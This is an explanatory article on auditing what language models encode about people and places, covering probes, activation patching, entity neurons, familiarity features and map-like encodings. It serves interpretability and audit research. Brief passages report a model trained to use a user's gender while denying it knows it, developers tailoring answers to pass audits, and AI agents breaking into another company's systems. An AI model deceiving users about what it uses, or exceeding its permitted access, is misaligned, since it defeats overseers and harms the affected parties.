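# What machine learning models encode about people and places, and how those representations can be audited

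## What a representation is, and what it means to audit one

A machine learning model turns inputs such as names, photographs or map coordinates into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Researchers can use the vectors inside a trained model to infer roughly where a city lies, whether a photograph contains a person, or whether a user is more likely a man or a woman. Often none of this information appears in what the model writes. A representation audit is a planned examination of these vectors to establish what information they hold about people or places and whether it affects the output.

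Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* that a chatbot's career advice can shift with a sport stored in its memory, towards jobs that stereotype assigns to women or to men, even when the user never mentions gender. For example, if a user once mentioned playing softball, that stored fact can affect the answer when they ask weeks later whether to become a doctor or a nurse.

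We can't tell from the advice alone what happened inside the model. The sport may have produced something like an internal guess at gender, which then changed the advice. Or the advice may have changed without any such guess, because softball appears near some occupations more often than others in the training text. The difference matters because a guess at gender could also affect replies about pay or health, and deleting the sport from memory wouldn't help much if a first name produced the same guess.

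### From text to activations

Nearly all current chatbots run on the transformer, a type of neural network. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, that vector has 2,880 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 in this model. Each layer has an attention module and a small network called an MLP. The attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, so "softball" can affect the vector at "nurse" many words later. The MLP works on each position separately.

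Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there. If *h*₀ is the starting vector at some position, and *a* and *m* are what attention and the MLP contribute at each layer, then after three layers the vector is

*h*₃ = *h*₀ + (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + (*a*₂ + *m*₂) + (*a*₃ + *m*₃).

This running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. The formula leaves out some rescaling between layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

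An activation is the vector at one layer for one token position. GPT-OSS has 24 layers, so a 30-token question produces 24 × 30 = 720 activations in the residual stream. These contain about two million numbers, which are the data that an audit analyzes.

An embedding is a fixed-length vector that represents an item. A token's starting vector is one example. Other systems compress a face or a square kilometre of land into a single embedding so that a computer can compare items by distance. Older word embeddings were static, so "Jordan" had the same vector in a text about basketball as in one about the Middle East. In a transformer, only the starting vector stays the same, and the activations in later layers depend on the context.

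### What counts as a representation

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the meanings of "representation" across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. In the loosest sense, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a heart rate represents excitement. A stricter sense requires information that is relevant to some goal and in a format the rest of the system could use. The signal leaving the retina, for example, contains enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process it much further before the identity is easy to read off. The strictest sense requires that the system actually use the information.

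Machine learning researchers mostly use "representation" in the loose sense, to mean a pattern in activations or embeddings that carries information about something. It is comparatively easy to show that a pattern does this, but a representation in this sense cannot be wrong, which is a problem for anyone who believes a model represents them incorrectly. If the activations for male nurses look like those for women, the pattern accurately tracks "woman or nurse". We can call that an error only if we have some account of what the pattern is for.

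*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a version of the philosopher Harding's definition, in which activations represent a property only if they correlate with it, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can also misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that criteria tied to one task lead to less general claims. That seems right, but it may not be a drawback for an audit, because evidence that gender affects a model's career advice isn't yet evidence that it affects the model's advice about loans.

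### Reading activations with a probe

The standard reading tool is the probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. Imagine a language model whose activations had only two numbers each, so that they fit on graph paper. An auditor feeds it six messages, three from users under 30 and three from users over 60, and records one activation for each:

| Age group | Activations | Second number minus first |
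|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | (1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 5) | 1, 2, 1 |
| Over 60 | (2, 1), (4, 2), (5, 4) | −1, −2, −1 |

Neither number alone separates the two age groups, since 2 and 4 each occur in both groups as the first number and as the second. But all the younger users lie above the diagonal and all the older ones below it, so the diagonal serves as a linear probe. A new message at (3, 5) scores 5 − 3 = 2, so the probe predicts a user under 30.

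The method is nearly the same with thousands of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant: score = *w* · *h* + *b*. The weights *w* define a direction, and the score measures how far an activation extends along it. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store many concepts as such directions. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

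The auditor has to test the probe on messages held back from its training, because a probe could score perfectly on 2,000 training messages even if their labels were random. In a plane, a line can separate any three points, however they are labeled, as long as they don't lie in a row. In 2,880 dimensions, a hyperplane can do the same for 2,881 points in general position.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the term "probe" for linear classifiers that measure how separable classes are at each layer without changing the network. A good score on new data shows that the information is available, but the probe may be detecting a correlated property instead of the intended one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may really be detecting which word it is looking at. Similarly, an age probe could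 be detecting mentions of pensions if all the older users in the sample mentioned theirs. A poor score proves even less, because the property may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) adds that a linear probe can fail even when the representation is linear, if the model packs many factors into the same space.

### Who is in the model

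The message "My sister shook Angela Merkel's hand in Bonn last week, and I missed it" refers to three people in different ways.

Merkel is a named individual in the training data. The model's information about her comes from its weights, the numbers set during training. Her name alone brings that information into the activations in anyone's conversation.

The sister exists only in the message, so the model builds whatever it represents about her from the words, and it can revise this as the story goes on. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, found similar updating for objects in simple texts. After somebody takes the key out of a chest, a probe can recover that the chest is empty, though no sentence states this.

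The user is the person who writes the message. Users rarely describe themselves in full, so the activations reflect cues such as a name, a hobby or a turn of phrase. A carelessly trained probe will mix up the user's attributes with those of other people in the text, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained theirs on messages that also mention someone different, such as a poor user's rich neighbour.

Places divide in the same way. Bonn is in the training data. A room that a user describes is only in the text, and *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses probes to test whether activations encode the positions of objects in such scenes. The user's own location may be revealed by a spelling habit or the name of a bus line. Among events, German reunification is in the training data, the handshake is in the message, and the user may be going through something they only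 hint at, such as a divorce or a job loss.

An auditor needs to know which of these they are examining before choosing a method. The model can produce text about Merkel, or a private person with a few web pages, without that person taking part in a conversation. Its representations of the sister and the user normally last only as long as the conversation, unless a memory feature carries the same cues into the next one.

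### Encoded, used, said

A property is *encoded* if someone can recover it from the activations, *used* if it changes the output, and *said* if it appears in words in the output. A property meets some of these conditions but not others more often than one might expect.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example of information that a model encodes but doesn't use. Suppose the paper's abstract label *Z* is the user's gender, with *Z* = 1 for women and *Z* = 0 for men. The model chooses between two answers, the first of which always scores 0, while the second scores *Z* − 2, which is −1 for women and −2 for men. If the model always picks the higher score, everyone gets the first answer, even though anyone who sees the scores can tell the user's gender with certainty. But chatbots often sample, so they sometimes give the lower-scoring answer.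 Under the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, women would then get the second answer 27% of the time and men 12%, so the output would depend on gender even though the activations hadn't changed.

Real models encode plenty of information that their task doesn't require. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about one kind of object in a photograph, and probes on the residual stream could still tell almost perfectly whether the picture contained a person. That result doesn't show whether the extra information affected the answer. Similarly, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that a secret word remains readable in a model's activations while the model works on something unrelated, and treats this as a lingering trace, not as a sign that the model uses the word. A model can even fail to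 use information that it needs. In one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer on 74% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one.

A model can also use information without stating it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tailor its answers to the user's gender but deny knowing it.

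Strictly speaking, a model can't use something it doesn't encode. It computes its output from its activations, so any property of the input that affects the output must first affect the activations. But a particular probe at a particular layer can miss that property.

A model can, in a slightly odd sense, say something correct about a user without encoding it. A chatbot that tells every user they are 35 will be right about some of them, even if nothing in its activations distinguishes those users from the rest. A model may also state something correctly and ignore it elsewhere, for instance by repeating a user's age on request while giving the same loan advice to people of all ages. Any claim that a model uses a piece of information therefore needs to specify which output it is used for.

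### Two kinds of audit

The more familiar kind of audit looks only at outputs. For example, an auditor submits the same job application under different names and compares the replies. These black-box audits need no access to activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it shows how the system actually behaves. These audits are also the better tool for many questions. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with different amounts of access, data and compute. For estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries and more computing power helped more than access to the internals. They used small classifiers and synthetic data, so the result may not fully carry over to chatbots, but comparing outputs is still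 a sound way to find out whether two groups get different results.

Outputs are less informative about why results differ and about untested inputs. Two models can give identical answers on a test but compute them in different ways, one of which fails on other inputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning, and that a developer who knows the tests can tailor the answers to them. Goyal and colleagues studied this kind of manipulation, in which a developer passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another, and found access to the model's internals decisive.

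In the softball player's case, an auditor can test whether the stored sport moves the activations along the same direction as the words "I'm a woman", whether a first name does too, and at which layer. The auditor can also detect that a model separates users by health or religion before any reply reveals it. Testing whether that separation affects the advice requires an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the activations. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction, counting auditing for sensitive information among the proper uses of a probe and claims that the model uses the information among the improper ones.

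All this requires more access than most outsiders get. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access from grey-box access, which includes some internals such as output probabilities or certain activations, and white-box access, which includes everything, including the weights. They call access to training data and documentation "outside-the-box". A probe needs activations and examples for which the auditor already knows the right label. An intervention needs permission to alter activations as well as read them. A company can in principle offer both through a controlled interface without handing over a copy of the model. The boundaries between these levels are not strict. Fedzechkina and colleagues used the model's highest output scores, which some commercial interfaces expose, to recover details that nobody had asked about.

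In practice, the developer decides how much access outside auditors get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term, and that two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to internals as "currently highly limited". Serious incidents haven't obviously changed this. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved.

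Models with published weights are the exception, because anyone with enough computing power can record and alter their activations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could probe four such models, but with OpenAI's closed GPT-5 they could examine only the advice it gave.

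## How a language model recognises a named person or place

A language model given the text "Barack Obama was born in" will probably continue with "Hawaii". The fact comes from the model's weights, and only the name identifies the person. Researchers can now trace much of this process inside small open models, and their findings help explain why chatbots make up facts about less famous people.

### From a name to a fact

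A language model processes "Barack" and "Obama" as separate tokens, and it splits rarer names into more pieces. Because the model processes text from left to right, its activations at "Barack" can't draw on the "Obama" that follows. The last token of a name is the first position where attention can combine all the pieces, so researchers usually measure activations there.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to trace how Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, gets from a name to an answer. They ran the model once on a prompt about an entity it had facts about and once on a similar prompt about an entity it didn't. Then they copied a single activation from the first run into the second and measured how much of the right answer's lead over a wrong one this restored. Suppose the model scores the right answer 4 points above the wrong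 one in the first run and 1 point below it in the second. If copying the activation puts the right answer 3 points ahead, it has recovered 4 of the 5 points, or 80%. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the relevant information is at each stage.

In Gemma 2, attention heads (the parallel units in an attention module) in early layers merge information from the name's tokens into the last one. In much later layers, other heads copy the relevant attribute from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Two of the most important heads for this copying are in layers 18 and 20 of the smallest version, which has 26 layers.

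Earlier work had already established this outline. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues traced factual recall largely to the MLPs that process the name, and their editing method, ROME, changes a fact by rewriting the weights of one such MLP. In 2023 Mor Geva and colleagues found that, after the name's tokens are merged, the MLPs add many attributes to the vector at the end of the name, regardless of the question, and later attention heads extract the one needed to answer it. So by the middle layers the vector at "Obama" may carry his birthplace, party and wife's name, and the words "was born in" determine which of these reaches the output. However, Peter Hase and colleagues showed, also in 2023, that the place where patching locates a fact is not necessarily the best place to edit it, so we shouldn't take these locations too literally as storage addresses.

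A model can also use shortcuts. Anthropic found one in 2025 when it traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays. Features for Jordan himself provided part of the support for "basketball", but the word "sport" also raised the scores of sports in general, as it would for any name in the question.

### Entity cells

The outline does not explain how the early layers determine which person the name refers to. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme possibility, that a single neuron is mostly responsible for this step. A neuron here is a pair of vectors inside an MLP. One detects a pattern in the residual stream, and the model adds the other to the stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. Yona and colleagues call a neuron that responds to one entity an entity cell, after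 the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

To find the cell for Donald Trump, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they compared each activation *a* with the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on 399 prompts that weren't about any chosen entity:

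*z* = (*a* − μ) / σ

They then gave each neuron a stability score:

*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

Both formulas also include a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The neuron with the highest score in the whole network is the candidate cell. For example, a neuron with *z* values of 9 and 11 on two prompts has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 100. A neuron with values of 2 and 18 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 8, so it scores only 12.5.

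One weakness of this score is its reliance on just two prompts per entity. A neuron with values of 1.00 and 1.01 scores about 202 and ranks above the other two, although it barely responds to the name. With so few prompts, some weakly responding neurons will probably score highest by chance, so high scores need to be confirmed with a causal test.

Researchers applied the method to 200 popular entities, including 48 people and 82 places, in seven models from five families. The results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, where 99% of the top cells were in layers 0 to 5 out of 28, even though the method does not favour early layers. The two exceptions were the titles "Power" and "Saw", which are also everyday words.

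The causal test was to multiply a cell's activation by a negative number. At a factor of −3, a normalised score for recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. A cell passed if suppressing it erased much of what the model could recall about the matching entity without disrupting the rest, and 131 of the 200 cells did. Cells for places passed more often (56 of 82) than cells for people (26 of 48). The cells for George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali failed.

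They also tried the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to the average over many entities. Then they switched on the cell for the entity whose name they had removed, such as Obama. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. The model met this standard on only 109 of 262 questions when given the real name, so they examined those 109. Switching on the right cell restored the answer in 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% for the average vector alone and 1.8% for a different entity's cell.

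The gap is striking, but the setup made the cell's task easier. The average vector already signals to the later layers that X is an entity, so the cell only has to select which one. The experimenters also tried nine strengths for each entity and kept the best. The weakest corresponds to the cell's ordinary value for that entity, and the strongest pushes it 200 times as far from the average, so some successes may depend on values that never occur in normal use.

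The neurons seem to follow identity more than spelling. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. But in the published list, some different entities share a top neuron: Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method takes its reading at the last word. That can't fully explain the overlaps, because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons. Anyone suppressing a neuron to delete facts about one person should first check which other people or places share it.

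Other models gave weaker results:

| Model | Entities whose cell passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of these, entities whose facts came back after injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, so ordinary chat training left most of the links between neurons and entities intact. Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same company, also has its candidate neurons in early layers, but the causal evidence is weaker. I think this is good evidence that one model identifies many famous entities through single neurons, but weak evidence about language models in general. Other models may use many neurons to identify each entity, which a search for single neurons would miss. All 200 entities are popular, so the study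 doesn't show whether the model has similar neurons for lesser-known people, such as a local councillor or a dentist.

### One name, several entities

"Georgia" is both a country and an American state, and a language model has to distinguish them by context. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (*On Entity Identification in Language Models*, 2025) measured how well five models do this, from GPT-2 to Llama-3 8B. For each entity, they drew a cluster around its average activation. They counted how many mentions of other entities fell inside the cluster and how many of its own fell outside, and combined the two counts into a score from 0 to 1.

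The models reached overall scores of about 0.8 to 0.9 on names that could refer to several things. In Llama-2 7B the score rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8, by which point the model distinguished the two Georgias. The models scored 0.66 to 0.8 at grouping different names for the same thing, and did worse when the names had little in common. For example, Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 for the Basque basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

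These figures are probably somewhat optimistic for obscure people, because Sakata and colleagues left out entities with fewer than five mentions in their data. They also fed each sentence to the model twice and took the reading at the second mention, when the model had already seen the words after the name. In a normal conversation, if someone writes "Georgia" before explaining which one they mean, the model has less context at that point. The researchers also compressed the activations in a way chosen to keep labelled entities apart, which shows that the distinction is encoded but not how far the model uses it.

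Without context, a model cannot tell apart two people who share a name, because identical text produces identical activations. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on historical figures from the Mongol world, including five cases in which two people had exactly the same name. Given only the names, every model failed all five cases. Given historical evidence to compare, one model, Sol, told four of the pairs apart and abstained on the fifth.

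### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Identifying which entity a name refers to is separate from detecting whether the model has any facts about that entity. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal that the model has such facts, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features. They tested Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then searched for features that were active on known entities and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse, and kept those that worked for all four types.

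They found both kinds, mostly in the middle layers. A feature for unknown entities responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown, to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men". One extra letter in Jordan's name was enough to trigger it, whereas misspellings of Obama usually led to the right cell in Qwen2.5-7B. The models differ, so these results may not contradict each other, but a misspelling can clearly affect whether a model recognises a name.

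Steering with these features changed whether the model refused to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity feature at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn, the small chat version of Gemma 2 refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly across all the questions.

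The fetching step is part of the reason. The attention heads that copy attributes to the end of the prompt attend more to the name when the entity is known. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known entities, so less information about them would have reached the output.

Anthropic's 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how recognising a name affects whether the model refuses to answer. The analysis used attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Features for "can't answer" are active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for unfamiliar names are active by default whenever a name appears. A familiar name activates features for that person, which suppress these default features. The name Michael Batkin doesn't, so when a user asks which sport he plays, the model responds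 with an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known entities, the model answered with a more or less random sport, in some cases chess.

Without the refusal, little would stop the model from guessing. When given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no user or assistant in the prompt, it continued with "pickleball". Its original training rewards such guesses because a sentence like that nearly always ends with a sport.

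The default refusal can also fail without any tampering. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not work on. The features for known entities were weakly active, which was apparently enough to suppress the refusal. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper. The model's check is therefore closer to a test of whether the name is familiar than of whether the model has the requested fact.

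### Does the model normally rely on this signal?

Later work mostly confirms that models encode familiarity. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes on twelve models from four families to tell real Polish people and cities from invented ones before the model began its answer. The probes' AUC was between 0.86 and 0.93 in the largest model of each family. Some of this performance may come from the invented names looking unusual, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79.

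The evidence on steering is less clear. Brzezinka computed the average difference between Gemma-4-12B's activations for known athletes and for obscure or invented ones, then added or subtracted it while the model was writing. Steering one way raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies for them. Random vectors of the same size only produced garbled text.

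Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, used a similar difference of averages in a small Gemma 2 model. It separated invented entities from real ones perfectly, but adding it to the activations, which was meant to increase refusals, led to fewer refusals and more invention. Amplifying a sparse autoencoder feature for unrecognised names up to 50 times didn't change refusals. They point out that the directions that detect an invented entity are nearly at right angles to the direction that produces a refusal, but the angle alone can't explain the failure, because the same was true of Brzezinka's familiarity and refusal directions, and steering with familiarity worked very well there. The two studies used different models and quite different questions, and I don't think we know which difference mattered.

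The most useful check is *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026), which retested the features of Ferrando and colleagues in the small Gemma 2 chat model and reproduced the main effect. Strong steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the share of questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When Che and Li instead set the feature to a high value within the range it takes on ordinary prompts, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Anthropic had noticed something similar in Claude, where interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects.

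Che and Li also asked the same questions using a common and a rare name for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The activation at the name evidently contains the information that improves accuracy, and the known-entity feature captures very little of it.

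In one attempt at replication in another model family, Caio Vicentino found that steering a single feature in a Qwen model didn't make it any better at judging when to answer, and that removing several features made it fabricate more.

I think the models encode familiarity with a name, and that large interventions on this encoding can switch refusals on and off. I am much less certain that the models ordinarily use the published features to decide whether to refuse. An auditor who finds the unknown-entity feature active on someone's name therefore can't assume that the model will decline to talk about them.

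### Why little-known people fare worst

If a dentist's name appears on only two or three web pages, there is a problem at nearly every step above.

When a person's full name appears only a few times in the training data, the early layers may not combine its pieces into a representation of a distinct person. The first name and the surname have often appeared separately, in other people's names. No experiment described here tests this directly, because the studies of entity cells and of shared names both left out rare entities, but we'd expect it from the way the layers combine the pieces of a name.

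Next, the model has few or no facts about the dentist to add and fetch. Brzezinka sorted real Polish people and cities into ten groups by how often people read their Wikipedia pages. In Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, the share of correct answers rose from 6% for the least-read group to 68% for the most-read. Unlike the people and cities in even the least-read group, the dentist has no Wikipedia page.

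The rest of the model works as usual. Words in the question such as "employer", "spouse" or "criminal record" still raise the scores of plausible answers through their general associations, just as "sport" raised the scores of sports. The model has to produce a next word, and if it doesn't refuse, the most likely one is a guess that would suit many people. The result reads like a recalled fact. People have sued over false statements of this kind.

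Refusing to answer protects someone whose name is completely unfamiliar to the model, but three of the four model families in Brzezinka's study never refused in 1,600 answers from the largest model of each. Gemma-4-12B, the exception, refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people but only 3% of the time for cities. This looks like caution about biographies in addition to any judgement of familiarity. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests models by name without looking inside them, also found that some models often admit they don't recognise a person, while others always write a confident biography.

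A partly familiar name may be riskier than a completely unfamiliar one. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model didn't have the fact. The same could easily happen with most questions about the life of someone with a minor public role.

The same steps can cause a model to confuse people who share a name. If the dentist is called Michael Jordan, the model treats the name as familiar and retrieves facts about the basketball player. Words such as "dentist in Leeds" can separate the two men, as context separated the two Georgias, but the name's association with the player is much stronger. Even when the context is enough, the model may have no information about the dentist. If a user types only the name, the model cannot tell which man is meant. The mistake is harder to notice when the model retrieves facts about someone less famous than the basketball player,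 because the user may not know that the other person exists.

Brzezinka suggests using a familiarity probe to make a system look up unfamiliar names before it answers. That could prevent many made-up claims about people like Michael Batkin. It would do little for the dentist called Michael Jordan, because the probe would classify his name as familiar.

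## How places, dates and events are encoded, and whether the result is a map

When a language model reads a familiar name, its activations encode many facts about it, including where a place is or when a person lived. Unlike most facts, locations and dates can be expressed as numbers, which allow finer comparisons than a label like "in France" does. A model that stored places the way a map does would put Paris nearer to London than to Lagos, even if no text had compared the three. Researchers disagree about whether language models store anything like a map.

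### Reading coordinates and dates from names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal world map from Llama-2, Meta's family of open models. They collected six lists of names and headlines with known locations or dates. The list of world places came from a database built on Wikipedia and left out places whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years. Another list contained historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, and another contained New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020.

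They ran every name through the model, on its own or after a short prompt, and recorded the activation at its last token in each layer. This gave them, for each layer, a matrix *A* with one row per name and 4,096 to 8,192 columns, depending on the size of the model. A second matrix *Y* held the true latitudes and longitudes, or the true dates. They then used ridge regression, which looks for the weights *W* that minimise

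‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖².

The first term is the squared error of the predictions on the training names. The second penalises large weights, so that the probe doesn't fit accidents in the training data. The solution is

*Ŵ* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*Y*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. For example, suppose an activation had only one number, which was −1, 0 and 1 for three places. One lies 20° south of their average latitude, one lies on it, and one lies 20° north of it. Then *A*ᵀ*A* is 2 and *A*ᵀ*Y* is 40, so the weight is 40/2 = 20 without a penalty and 40/4 = 10 if λ is 2.

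Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes on names that they had kept out of the training data. Their main measure was R², which is 1 minus the squared error of the predictions divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. These are the scores 60% of the way through the layers:

| List | Names | Target | R², 7B model | R², 13B model | R², 70B model |
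|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

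Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, which is why Gurnee and Tegmark call the representations linear. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving the name also made little difference, so the model seems to encode the location whenever the name appears. Scores were lowest for New York, probably because most of its schools, churches and bridges are obscure.

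In "Language Models Represent Space and Time", Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn more than a large collection of superficial statistics and have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They left open whether the models use these ingredients for wider inference and prediction.

### A high score without a map

Gurnee and Tegmark also raised the main objection to their own result. Perhaps the model encodes only which country a place is in, using a separate direction for each country, and has no information about where the countries lie. The probe could still learn from its training labels to predict 60° north when the Norway direction is active and 39° north when the Portugal direction is. Six cities, with latitudes rounded to whole degrees, are enough to show how well this works:

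| City | True latitude | Average for its country | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kristiansand | 58° | 60° | 2° |
| Oslo | 60° | 60° | 0° |
| Ålesund | 62° | 60° | −2° |
| Faro | 37° | 39° | 2° |
| Lisbon | 39° | 39° | 0° |
| Porto | 41° | 39° | −2° |

The average of all six latitudes is 49.5°. Guessing that average for every city gives a total squared error of 677.5. Guessing each city's country average instead reduces the error to 16, so R² is 1 − 16/677.5 = 0.98. But these guesses don't order the cities within either country, and they give Kristiansand the same latitude as Ålesund, which is more than 400 km further north.

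If the predictions were instead 48°, 50° and 52° for the Norwegian cities and 47°, 49° and 51° for the Portuguese ones, they would order the cities within each country perfectly, but every prediction would be 10° off and R² would be only 0.11. On a list that covers the whole world, R² mostly depends on getting the country right.

To test the objection, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on data that left out one country, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. If every country had its own unrelated direction, the probes couldn't locate these places. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Chance would give 0.5, and lower is better. In the 70B model, this share was 0.07 when the training data included the country and 0.16 when it didn't. Predictions for a missing country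 tended to be in the right direction but at the wrong distance.

Leaving out a New York borough raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not much better than chance, but leaving out a century of historical figures barely changed it (0.115 against 0.119). Gurnee and Tegmark call the tests weak evidence that the model has learned positions, because it might instead have features for regions that cross national borders.

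### The same test with word vectors

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis for world places and historical figures, using static word vectors instead of a language model. The three published sets of vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, reflect how often words appear near each other. Barenholtz represented a name like "Columbia University" by averaging the vectors of its words, which discards their order.

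With the original split into training and test names, the same kind of probe predicted coordinates from the averages with R² values of 0.50 to 0.59, and year of death with values of 0.42 to 0.57. So a probe can predict about half the variation from averages that few people would call a model of the world.

Individual words show where the location signal comes from. The vectors of places further east tend to be closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while places further west tend to be closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Southern places tend to be closer to "dengue". A probe can estimate coordinates by combining thousands of these associations, even though none of the words is itself a coordinate.

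Llama-2-7B still did much better in Barenholtz's replication, with an R² of 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. Most of that advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Differences between countries account for about 96% of the variation in latitude, and differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variation in year of death. Assigning each place the average position of its true country, as in the toy example, gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. This beats Llama-2, even though it doesn't order places within a country.

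Some of the remaining gap arises because an average of word vectors doesn't identify which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has one static vector for each Wikipedia article. The comparison below covers only names that have such a vector. The correlations measure how well each method orders places within their own country, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

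| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
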